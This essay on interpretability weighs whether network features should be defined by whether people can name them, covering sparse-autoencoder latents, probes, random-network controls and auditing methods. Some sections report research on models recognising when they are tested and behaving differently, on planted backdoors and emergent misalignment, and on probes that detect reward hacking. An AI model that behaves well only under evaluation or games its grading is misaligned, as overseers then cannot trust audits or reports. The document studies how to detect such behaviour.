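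*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster method and tests it on the same collection of biographies. The method needs fewer latents than SHIFT and much less computing time, particularly for large models. A person still chooses which latents to remove, but here looks specifically for ones connected with gender.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

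A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass an audit and then misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic investigated this possibility for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and published the results in the model's system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests.

One part of the investigation compared the model at different stages of post-training, when a developer shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations, including one labeled "AI safety", fired more often as post-training went on.

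Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that evaluation-related features fired on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The experiments in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covered honeypots, which are situations set up to tempt a model into misbehaving, and audits lasting several turns of conversation.

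The drop in mentions of testing supports the labels because it is the effect they predict. The rise in misbehavior is harder to interpret, because suppressing any direction strongly enough can disturb a model. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests influenced some of its behavior even when the model did not mention being tested. But even with this recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. The ordinary tests had probably made the model look somewhat better aligned than it was, without hiding severe misalignment.

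Anthropic used labeled latents again in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that work, the researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the latents that mattered causally. The labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "rootkit/backdoor" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

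Auditors can easily read too much into these labels. A latent labeled "avoiding suspicion" might fire when the model is trying to avoid suspicion, or equally when it reads a spy novel. In 2024, after finding latents for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues similarly warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. To tell them apart, an auditor has to look at when the latent fires during the model's own actions and what changes when the auditor switches it off.

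In June 2026, Anthropic again reported on evaluation awareness, writing that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, it published a score for how often this awareness seemed to matter.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how the scoring works. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

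As cheema points out, this figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the researchers answered this at least partly by suppressing the representation and observing the effect. A judge who concludes from the readouts that awareness shaped a choice is making a causal claim, which an intervention can test.

### Finding behavior that researchers have planted

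Auditors rarely know what hidden behaviors a real model has, so they can't easily tell how well their tools work. To test the tools, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and check whether an auditor can find it.

Several tools have passed tests of this kind without using a list of labeled units. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words from the model's own vocabulary. The lens produced "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to be prone to writing malicious code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully when they had a tool that describes activations directly in words. So auditors need some way to turn activations into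 words, but it does not have to use named units.

Auditors can also use labeled neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, tested whether neurons could help with safety work in models with public weights. Neurons are already part of the model, so this approach doesn't require training an SAE. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions of when they fired, and readouts of what they added to the model's output.

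In the auditing experiments, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights, so every neuron has an obvious counterpart. Latents from two separately trained SAEs don't match one-to-one. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in their original training, which makes the comparison easier to interpret.

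The models had three kinds of planted behavior. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears in the input. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. The rest had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, from training data that seems unrelated to it. In these experiments, neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behavior.

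Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that still has the knowledge but fails to produce it can give the same wrong answer as one that has forgotten it, so auditors can tell the two apart better by looking inside the model than by quizzing it.

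The neurons did less well at detecting harmful text. They generally beat keyword or similarity searches, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adding to its activations.

### Why not just train a classifier?

The main objection to relying on named features is that an auditor who already knows what to look for doesn't need them. The auditor can collect examples with and without the property, record the model's activations on each, and train a classifier, often called a probe. A simple version is

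$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $x$ is a layer's list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Somebody has to name the property in order to label the examples, but nobody has to find a latent or neuron that matches it.

Probes can work well in practice. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. These probes are efficient enough to monitor models in real time and at scale. Google DeepMind found in 2025 that trained classifiers did better than sparse autoencoders at one similar detection task, and other comparisons have often had the same result.

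It is not very surprising that a probe can detect a property better than a single SAE latent. Training a probe adjusts $w$ to detect the property, while training an SAE rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations. If three latents each fire on a different third of all cases of reward hacking, the best single latent misses two thirds of the cases, but a probe can learn to detect all three groups. A probe can also use information that the SAE loses. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the latents may have missed up to 35 percent of it.

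The usual reply is that audits are often open-ended. An auditor can't collect examples of a behavior that nobody has thought of, and sometimes the available examples don't separate the right property from the wrong one. For example, a probe for profession trained on the biased biographies is the same as the original classifier, which is 61.9 percent accurate. But an auditor who had labeled biographies of male nurses and female professors could train a probe that reached 93 percent, and wouldn't need to inspect latents.

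Names alone do not help an auditor find unexpected behavior, however, because searching the labels for "deception" requires having already thought of deception. Labels help mainly when the auditor first selects units some other way, such as by how much they changed during fine-tuning or how strongly they affect a suspicious answer. The auditor can then read a short list of labels and may find one that nobody would have searched for.

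The neuron study supports this reply better than SHIFT does, because its auditing methods compare two versions of a model and do not need labeled examples of the hidden behavior. But researchers had planted those behaviors, and an auditor who knows that something is wrong with a model will look harder than one who doesn't. An auditor can use both methods, for example by finding a suspicious behavior through named units, collecting examples of it, and training a probe to monitor it.

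### When no feature has the name "deception"

If an auditor searches the labels for "deception", "lying" and "concealment" and finds nothing, they cannot conclude that the model does not represent deception, let alone that it does not deceive.

The SAE may not have a latent for the concept an auditor is looking for. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE needs more latents to represent rarer concepts, and they described their own list of latents as incomplete. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) gives some direct evidence from SAEs specialized to capture rare concepts. In an experiment with the same biographies as SHIFT, these SAEs contributed additional latents that were important to the classifier. The additional latents explained some of the computation that a general-purpose SAE had left in its error, the part of the activations that its latents fail to reproduce, so a search through that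 SAE's labels could not have found them.

A suitable latent may also have a misleading label, like the latent for "coff" labeled "references to coffee". The representation may be in a layer the auditor did not examine, or spread over many units, none of which looks like deception by itself. An auditor who looks only at latents that fire during a test may find none for deception because the model had no reason to deceive anyone in that test.

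How much an unsuccessful search should reassure the auditor depends on how often the method would succeed if there were something to find. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the representation, and let $q$ be the probability that the search finds it if it exists. If the search never gives a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)}$$

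For an auditor who starts at 50 percent, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5 percent if the search detects 95 percent of such representations, but only to about 44 percent if it detects 20 percent. Researchers can estimate $q$ by planting behaviors and searching for them, but a behavior that arises by itself may be easier or harder to find.

An auditor who looks for deception latents in a language model and finds none should suspect the search. Language models learn from huge amounts of text about liars and frauds, and Templeton's team found latents for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. A model that can write a convincing con artist very probably represents deception in some way. The auditor needs to know whether that representation is influencing what the model does now, which a list of labels can't show.

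The strong version of the naming definition makes such a result especially easy to misreport. If a unit without a fitting label is not a feature, an auditor could correctly state that a network has no deception feature even when an unlabeled unit causes it to deceive people. A regulator would probably find this reassuring. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. A more careful auditor would report which layers and inputs the search covered, and what share of planted cases the same method found.

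## Is it circular to define features by whether people can name them?

Someone who calls the naming definition circular may be making any of three complaints, each of which needs its own answer. The claim that networks have interpretable features may be true only because of how "feature" is defined. Researchers may have chosen their methods because the results are easy to label. Or the language models that grade labels may be too similar to the ones that write them.

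### Does the definition make the claim empty?

The complaint about wording runs as follows:

1. A unit is a feature only if it matches a concept people can name.
2. A unit that matches a concept people can name is interpretable.
3. So every feature is interpretable, in any network whatsoever.
4. Conclusion: someone who hears that a network's features are interpretable learns nothing about the network.

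Anyone who holds the strong version of the naming definition has to accept this, but the conclusion covers less than it seems to. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true in every town, whereas somebody has to count to find out whether a town has 400 bachelors. The corresponding count for a network is the share of its units that qualify:

$$\rho=\frac{\left|\{u\in U:\ \max_{c\in V}s(u,c,D)\ge t\}\right|}{|U|}$$

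Here $U$ is the set of units examined, and the symbols for the vocabulary, fit score, probe dataset and cut-off are the same as in the written-out definition. The definition determines what counts as a feature, but $\rho$ can still be anything from 0 to 1. The claim "networks have interpretable features" is true by definition if it means that all features are interpretable, but it is informative if it means that many units are features.

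Bau and colleagues showed in Network Dissection that $\rho$ can change even when the network's behavior doesn't. Let $f(x)$ be a layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $g$ be the rest of the network. A rotation $Q$ replaces the layer's units with new ones, each a weighted mixture of the old. If the rest of the network begins by undoing the rotation, nothing changes in the output:

$$g'(r)=g(Q^{\top}r)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g'(Qf(x))=g(f(x))$$

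The two networks give the same answer for every image, but when Bau and colleagues applied their labeling procedure to the rotated units, fewer of them matched a concept than of the original units. Concepts therefore fit some sets of directions better than others, and a network doesn't need nameable units to classify well. A plausible reason is that the network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which gives the original axes a role that arbitrary directions lack.

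Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons in a language model compute. Labels can be compared in the same way. If neuron labels reach a detection accuracy of 95 percent, this is evidence that neurons are special only to the extent that labels for random directions in the same layer score lower.

The interpretable share also seems to differ between networks. Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata counts 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Some of the increase may come from better tools, since Cammarata also blames weak tools for the early results. Still, a share that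 can vary this much isn't fixed by definition.

To report $\rho$, researchers have to count the failures too. Templeton and colleagues chose the first four latents they introduced, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, for their straightforward interpretations, and warned that these latents were not representative. A few such examples out of 34 million latents establish very little beyond the fact that $\rho$ is above zero.

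### Did researchers choose the method for its labels?

The next complaint concerns evidence, and someone who rejects the naming definition could make it too:

1. Researchers keep a method partly because its outputs are easy to label.
2. A method that survives for this reason will have outputs that are easy to label, whether or not it finds the parts the network really uses.
3. An observation that is equally likely either way supports neither possibility.
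4. Conclusion: easy labels don't show that the method found the network's real parts.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Templeton's team had no gold standard for judging an SAE, so they used the training loss. One reason they gave was that SAEs with a low loss tended to produce interpretable latents. This selects for interpretability only mildly, because it affects general settings and not individual latents. But it means the team would have considered an SAE with mostly unreadable latents a failure.

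The second premise says that easy labels are likely regardless. How much that matters depends on two probabilities. Let $R$ mean that the method has found real parts and $E$ that its outputs are easy to label. Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(\neg R\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid \neg R)}\times\frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}$$

Suppose a method has a 90 percent chance of producing easily labeled features if it works. If it has an 85 percent chance of producing them even when it doesn't work, seeing them multiplies the odds that it works by only 1.06. If that chance is 10 percent instead, seeing them multiplies the odds by nine. Researchers can estimate how often easy labels appear when the method doesn't work by applying it where there are no learned parts to find.

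### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they also trained SAEs on three versions with random weights. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was similar but kept the trained token embeddings.

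They also built a control they expected to fail. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the model's input carried no consistent information about the text.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters write the labels. The same model then graded the labels by fuzzing, the test in which a judge decides whether marks are on the right tokens. They reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

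In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For example, sixteen randomly sampled latents from the trained model scored between 0.625 and 0.993, and five from the control's earlier layers scored between 0.464 and 0.565.

The contrast with the control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still gives the same token the same embedding each time, and text is already made of recurring items of which only a few are present at once. If the input is a sparse combination of such items, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, with the few active items in $z$, their directions in $D$ and some noise $\varepsilon$, then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

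$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

The items have new directions, but the combination is as sparse as before, and an SAE can find it. In small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their input look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The latents fit this explanation. For example, one latent from a fully randomized model fires on the word "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in "Hans Christian Andersen". People can easily name the word it fires on, but the network has learned nothing about religion or Danish authors.

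Trained models differed from random ones in a way the average score didn't show. Heap's team measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. The random models' latents that did fire on many different tokens tended to have poorly fitting labels. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and also had labels that fit, which is much better evidence of learning than a high average score.

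The overlap is not universal. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of one-layer language models in which label scores separated trained from random networks well, and one on board games in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. Their own result shows that $P(E\mid\neg R)$ can be high for language models, which the complaint about selection depends on. They agree that it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

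A high label score is also weak evidence that an SAE is good. When Heap's team trained SAEs with very few latents on the one-billion-parameter model, the SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately, but their label scores stayed much the same.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A different control keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this mainly on Google's Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's encoder decides when each latent fires, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

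- **Fixed directions:** the decoder keeps its random starting directions, and the encoder learns.
- **Nearly fixed directions:** the decoder may learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- **Fixed firing patterns:** the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the level at which latents fire and the decoder.

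GPT-4o mini wrote labels for 200 latents from each SAE, then used each label to sort 100 passages, half of which made its latent fire. For one widely used type of SAE, the labels were 90 percent accurate on average for the fully trained version and 88 percent for the version with nearly fixed directions.

The table gives three other measures for the same type of SAE. Variance explained measures how closely the SAE's copy matches the original. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a text's topic or programming language, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing measures whether changing some latents alters one fact without altering others.

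| Sparse autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly fixed directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed firing patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. This slightly overstates the result, because no single baseline matches them on both probing and editing. The baseline closest to them on probing is well behind on editing, and the one closest on editing is behind on probing. Across two language models and several types of SAE, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the differences were often small, and much smaller than one would expect between real parts and random ones.

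How random the baselines are also matters. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is perpendicular to $r$ and training can choose it freely. If the network has a real feature along $v$, the latent's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the 0.8 limit of any starting direction, so no latent can line up with it closely. But a partial match is possible, and may be enough for a good label.

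Tightening the limit to 0.95 partly answers this point, since it reduces the free component from 0.6 to about 0.3. Editing fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64.

For labels that describe when a latent fires, the most informative baseline is the one with fixed firing patterns, since a latent with a fixed direction can still learn when to fire. Labels did much worse on this baseline, with only about 30 percent of the latents scoring above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Learning when to fire therefore makes latents much easier to name, while learning the exact directions seems to make little difference.

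Korznikov's team also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those of a real network, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance without recovering most of the true features.

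### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal seemed to follow the emotions in the pictures. It tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 positive results.

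Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they search tens of thousands of latents for the best match to a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every finding with what the same method finds in networks that lack the mechanism in question. If $T$ is the score for the real network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the scores for $B$ randomized ones, then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\left|\{b:\ T_b\ge T\}\right|}{B+1}$$

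estimates how often a randomized network would do at least as well. With 20 randomized networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

That paper's experiments use probes instead of SAEs. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing. But at every layer, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of probes on the random copies.

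For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In another experiment, probes used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. After the last random layer, the figure was still about 38 percent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last few layers.

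BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and even a random network gives "awful" its own pattern of activations, so a probe can do better than guessing by using information that was already in the input. Comparing the probe with one trained on a randomized network is a better way to measure what training added.

### Do similar models just agree with each other?

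The remaining complaint is about the labelers:

1. One language model writes a label, and the same model or a similar one grades it.
2. Models that learned from similar text make similar associations and read vague phrases in similar ways.
3. They may therefore agree about a label that fits the unit badly, or that a person would read differently.
4. Conclusion: agreement between them may reflect shared habits rather than the unit.

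Using the same model to write labels and judge them is common. Heap et al. used one Llama model for both tasks, and Korznikov et al. used GPT-4o mini for both. But detection and fuzzing score the judge's answers against recorded activations, which neither the labeling model nor the judge controls. A label that both models would rate highly because they share the same biases can still lead to wrong predictions about which passages activate the feature.

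The control with changing embeddings shows this. The labeler described one of the control's latents as responding to "various tokens including articles, conjunctions, prepositions, nouns, and adjectives". The same model then scored 0.497 using that label, slightly worse than guessing. If shared habits alone produced high scores, the control would have scored high too.

Shared habits are more of a problem when the judge gives an opinion instead of a prediction, as Claude 3 Opus did when it rated passages for Templeton's team. A judge that saw a connection to neuroscience in any scientific text would rate "brain sciences" highly, and the activations could not reveal the mistake. Having the judge also rate passages where the latent is inactive would expose this bias.

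A high score on a prediction test shows only that a label is useful to a model, but the naming definition requires a label that *people* understand. If the labeler and the judge both use "formal contexts" in the same peculiar way, the judge will predict well from the label and people will predict badly from it. Researchers can check for this by having people make the predictions, or at least a model from an unrelated family. The problem matters less in the comparisons of trained and random networks, since the same model graded both. Shared habits could raise both scores without creating the difference between them or hiding a large one.

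### What prediction and intervention add

A label can fail when tested on inputs the labeler never saw, and most of the early labels for GPT-2 XL did. Passing is therefore informative, but only about when the unit fires, and a unit in a random network can also pass.

Joshi and colleagues place this kind of evidence on the lowest level of a three-level scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The levels are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. For example, a layer's activations might predict whether a model refuses a request only because both depend on something represented in an earlier layer. The prediction would be accurate even if changing those activations had no effect on refusals.

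Interventions avoid this circularity because the effect of switching off a unit on the network's output doesn't depend on how easy the unit is to label. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons by switching them off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, so the concepts people read from a neuron's output were mostly coherent even when the inputs that activated it looked unrelated.

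Interventions can also fail to reveal parts that matter. Suppose two units $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off $A$ doesn't change the output, because $B$ still carries the signal, but forcing $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 does. An investigator who only switched units off, one at a time, would conclude that neither mattered. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found in practice that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

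A successful intervention also doesn't prove that a unit is one of the network's real parts. In Korznikov's editing test, the edit has to change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer for the language people speak there. The researchers train a selector to choose which latents to copy over from "Tokyo". With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, the selector can probably build a suitable change out of random ones. In a later layer of Gemma, every SAE and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

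However, a selector that can combine any latents is a weak test of a single label. A stricter test would be to predict from one latent's label how changing it will affect the output, then make the change and compare its effect with that of equally large changes along random directions. The experiment in which a latent for "mentions of coffee" changed a model's favorite drink came close to this, but it lacked the comparison with random directions.

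### Which complaints survive?

Only the complaint about wording applies to nameability as a definition. It means that "all features are interpretable" can't count as a discovery, but it doesn't affect claims about how many units qualify as features. The random networks raise a separate concern that the definition is too broad. If a good label is enough, then the latent for "Christian" in a network that has learned nothing is a feature. A defender can accept this, since the latent does carry information about the text, but must then give up the idea that finding features means finding something the network learned.

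The complaint about selection applies to using nameability to measure whether a method works, and it largely holds for SAEs. An average label score of 0.90 means little when a baseline that learned only part of its directions reaches 0.88. The complaint is weaker for neurons, because nobody invented neurons to be easy to label, and the rotation experiment shows that other axes do worse. The complaint about similar models also concerns measurement. It is serious for ratings, but much less so for predictions that researchers check against activations.

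Which control a researcher needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The label fits this unit | Unseen inputs, including near misses, and the same label tried on other units |
| People understand the label | Predictions by people, or by a model from an unrelated family |
| The network learned this in training | The same method applied to the same architecture with random weights |
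| These units are special | Rotated axes, random directions, or SAEs with random parts |
| The unit has the effect its label implies | An equally large change along random directions |

Most of these controls take little compute compared with training a language model. Rotating a layer's activations takes at most one run of the network, and reusing labels on the wrong units takes only more grading. SAEs with random parts take more compute. Korznikov's team needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each. A researcher who has already trained an SAE and used a language model to label it usually has the resources to run at least one of these controls.

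## What counts as one concept?

Applying the naming definition requires deciding whether a label stands for one concept or several. The best-known hard case is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The label "cat face or car front" is short, everyone understands it, and it may fit the neuron's activations well. Researchers still count two concepts and call the neuron polysemantic. They must be using a rule that accepts "cat" and "car" as single concepts but rejects "cat or car". The usual short versions of the naming definition don't include such a rule. In the written-out definition, it belongs to the vocabulary $V$.

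### Joining names with "or"

Take a vocabulary of ten names for ten kinds of object, and a dataset in which every image shows exactly one kind. Assume that units respect these categories, so a unit that fires on one cat fires on all cats. If a label may contain only one name, there are 10 labels. If it may also join two names with "or", the 45 possible pairs raise the total to 55. With $n$ names and at most $k$ of them in a label, the total is

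$$N(n,k)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{n}{j}$$

A unit can fire on any combination of the ten kinds, so there are $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ possible units that fire on at least one kind. The table shows how many of them have a label that fits perfectly.

| Names allowed in a label | Possible labels | Possible units with a perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 55 | 5% |
| 3 | 175 | 17% |
| 5 | 637 | 62% |
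| 10 | 1,023 | 100% |

If a label can list any number of things, a unit that fires on cats, cars, violins and soup has a perfectly accurate label, and so does every other unit that fires at all. The definition then excludes no unit that respects the ten categories.

The number of possible labels grows much faster with a realistic vocabulary. Bau and colleagues used 1,197 concepts in Network Dissection. Allowing pairs as well would have given them 717,003 labels to try, and adding triples would have given them about 286 million. Some of those labels would fit a given unit by chance, so a cut-off that is strict for single names becomes lenient for combinations.

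Allowing only one name per label doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of cats and 100 of cars, and a unit fires on all of them and nothing else. The labels "cat" and "car" each have an $F_1$ of $2\times100/(200+100)$, or 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.6, the unit counts as both a cat feature and a car feature, though each label leaves out half of what the unit responds to.

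A compromise is to allow longer labels but subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for every name after the first:

$$s_\lambda(u,c)=s(u,c,D)-\lambda\,(|c|-1)$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of names in the label. "Cat or car" has an $F_1$ of 1, so it scores higher than "cat" whenever $\lambda$ is below one third. Nothing about the network determines what $\lambda$ should be.

### Longer labels fit better

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection by joining its concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to form labels such as "(water or river) and not blue". Their search started with the single concepts that overlapped most with a unit's activations, then added one concept at a time and kept the best formulas at each step. The labels fit the units better as the formulas grew longer.

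Some of this improvement is guaranteed, because adding labels to the vocabulary cannot lower the best score, even for a unit that responds to an arbitrary mixture of things. To learn how much of the improvement comes from the network, an investigator would have to run the same search on random directions and compare the gains.

The number of names in a label also doesn't determine whether people would accept it as one concept. A label for related things can have the same length and score as one for unrelated things. "Water or river" joins obviously related things, but the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that Mu and Andreas also reported neurons that seemed to fire on unrelated concepts.

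### Which labels are short?

A label's length depends on the vocabulary. In the ten-category example, a unit that fires on everything except cats needs a label with nine names if names can only be combined with "or". If the vocabulary also includes "not", the label can be shortened to "not cat".

Whether something counts as one concept also depends on which names people start with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if somebody first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colors. To an English speaker, "grue" looks like two concepts and a date joined together. But people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" just as complicated, because they would have to define it as grue if examined before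 the date and bleen otherwise.

If a label may contain only one name, which units count as features depends on the language of the labels. Imagine a language in which "cag" means a cat by day or a car at night, and "dac" means a car by day or a cat at night. A unit that fires on all cats has a one-word label in English, but speakers of this language would have to call it "cag by day or dac at night". They would have a one-word label, "cag", for a unit that fires on cats by day and cars at night, which English speakers would need a longer phrase to describe. The two groups would disagree about which unit is a feature, although they are examining the same network on the same images.

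The choice of vocabulary matters less for long descriptions. If every word of one vocabulary can be defined in at most $m$ words of the other, a label of $n$ words needs at most $mn$ words after translation. An investigator who accepts descriptions of a thousand words might not mind if translation made them four times as long, but under a limit of one or two names, the same increase can determine whether a feature counts as one concept.

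Real networks have a milder version of the problem. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in the larger ones, separate neurons cover specific kinds. The broad neuron counts as having one concept because English has the word "car". In a language with words only for the specific kinds, its label would be a long list joined by "or".

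A natural reply is that nobody uses words like "grue" or "cag". Goodman similarly argued that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue" because people have successfully used it in far more past predictions. Someone who holds the naming definition can adopt this answer, since the definition already refers to people. But then a short label is evidence about the history of human language as well as about the network.

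### Counting regions instead of words

An investigator could try to use geometry rather than words to decide what counts as one concept. The investigator would count one concept if the region of activation space in which a unit fires is in one piece.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out what such regions look like for latents in a standard SAE. A latent fires on an activation $x$ when $w\cdot x+b$ is above zero, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose it fires on a cat picture with activation $x$ and a car picture with activation $y$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

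$$w\cdot(\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y)+b=\alpha(w\cdot x+b)+(1-\alpha)(w\cdot y+b)>0$$

The latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so if it fires on the cat and the car, it also fires on every point on the straight line between them. The region where it fires is therefore always a single piece. A rule that counts each connected piece as one concept gives every such latent exactly one concept, so it excludes no more than a rule that allows unlimited use of "or".

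People still see two concepts, possibly because the dataset contains cats and cars but nothing in between. Whether this gap matters depends on what, if anything, would fall between the two.

### Categories that need an explanation

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985) asked why some collections of things form a sensible category and others don't. They argued that similarity alone can't explain the difference, because any two things have endless properties in common. For example, plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than a tonne and exist in the solar system. Judging similarity requires knowing which properties matter, and they argued that people get this knowledge from their theories about the world. Children, pets and photo albums seem like an arbitrary list until somebody explains that these are things to save from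 a burning house.

On this view, learning something new can change an investigator's count of concepts, even if the vocabulary and the network stay the same. The cat-and-car neuron may be an example. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Cammarata now contends that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common. If he is right, an investigator who had counted two concepts, cats and cars, could now count one, the V shape.

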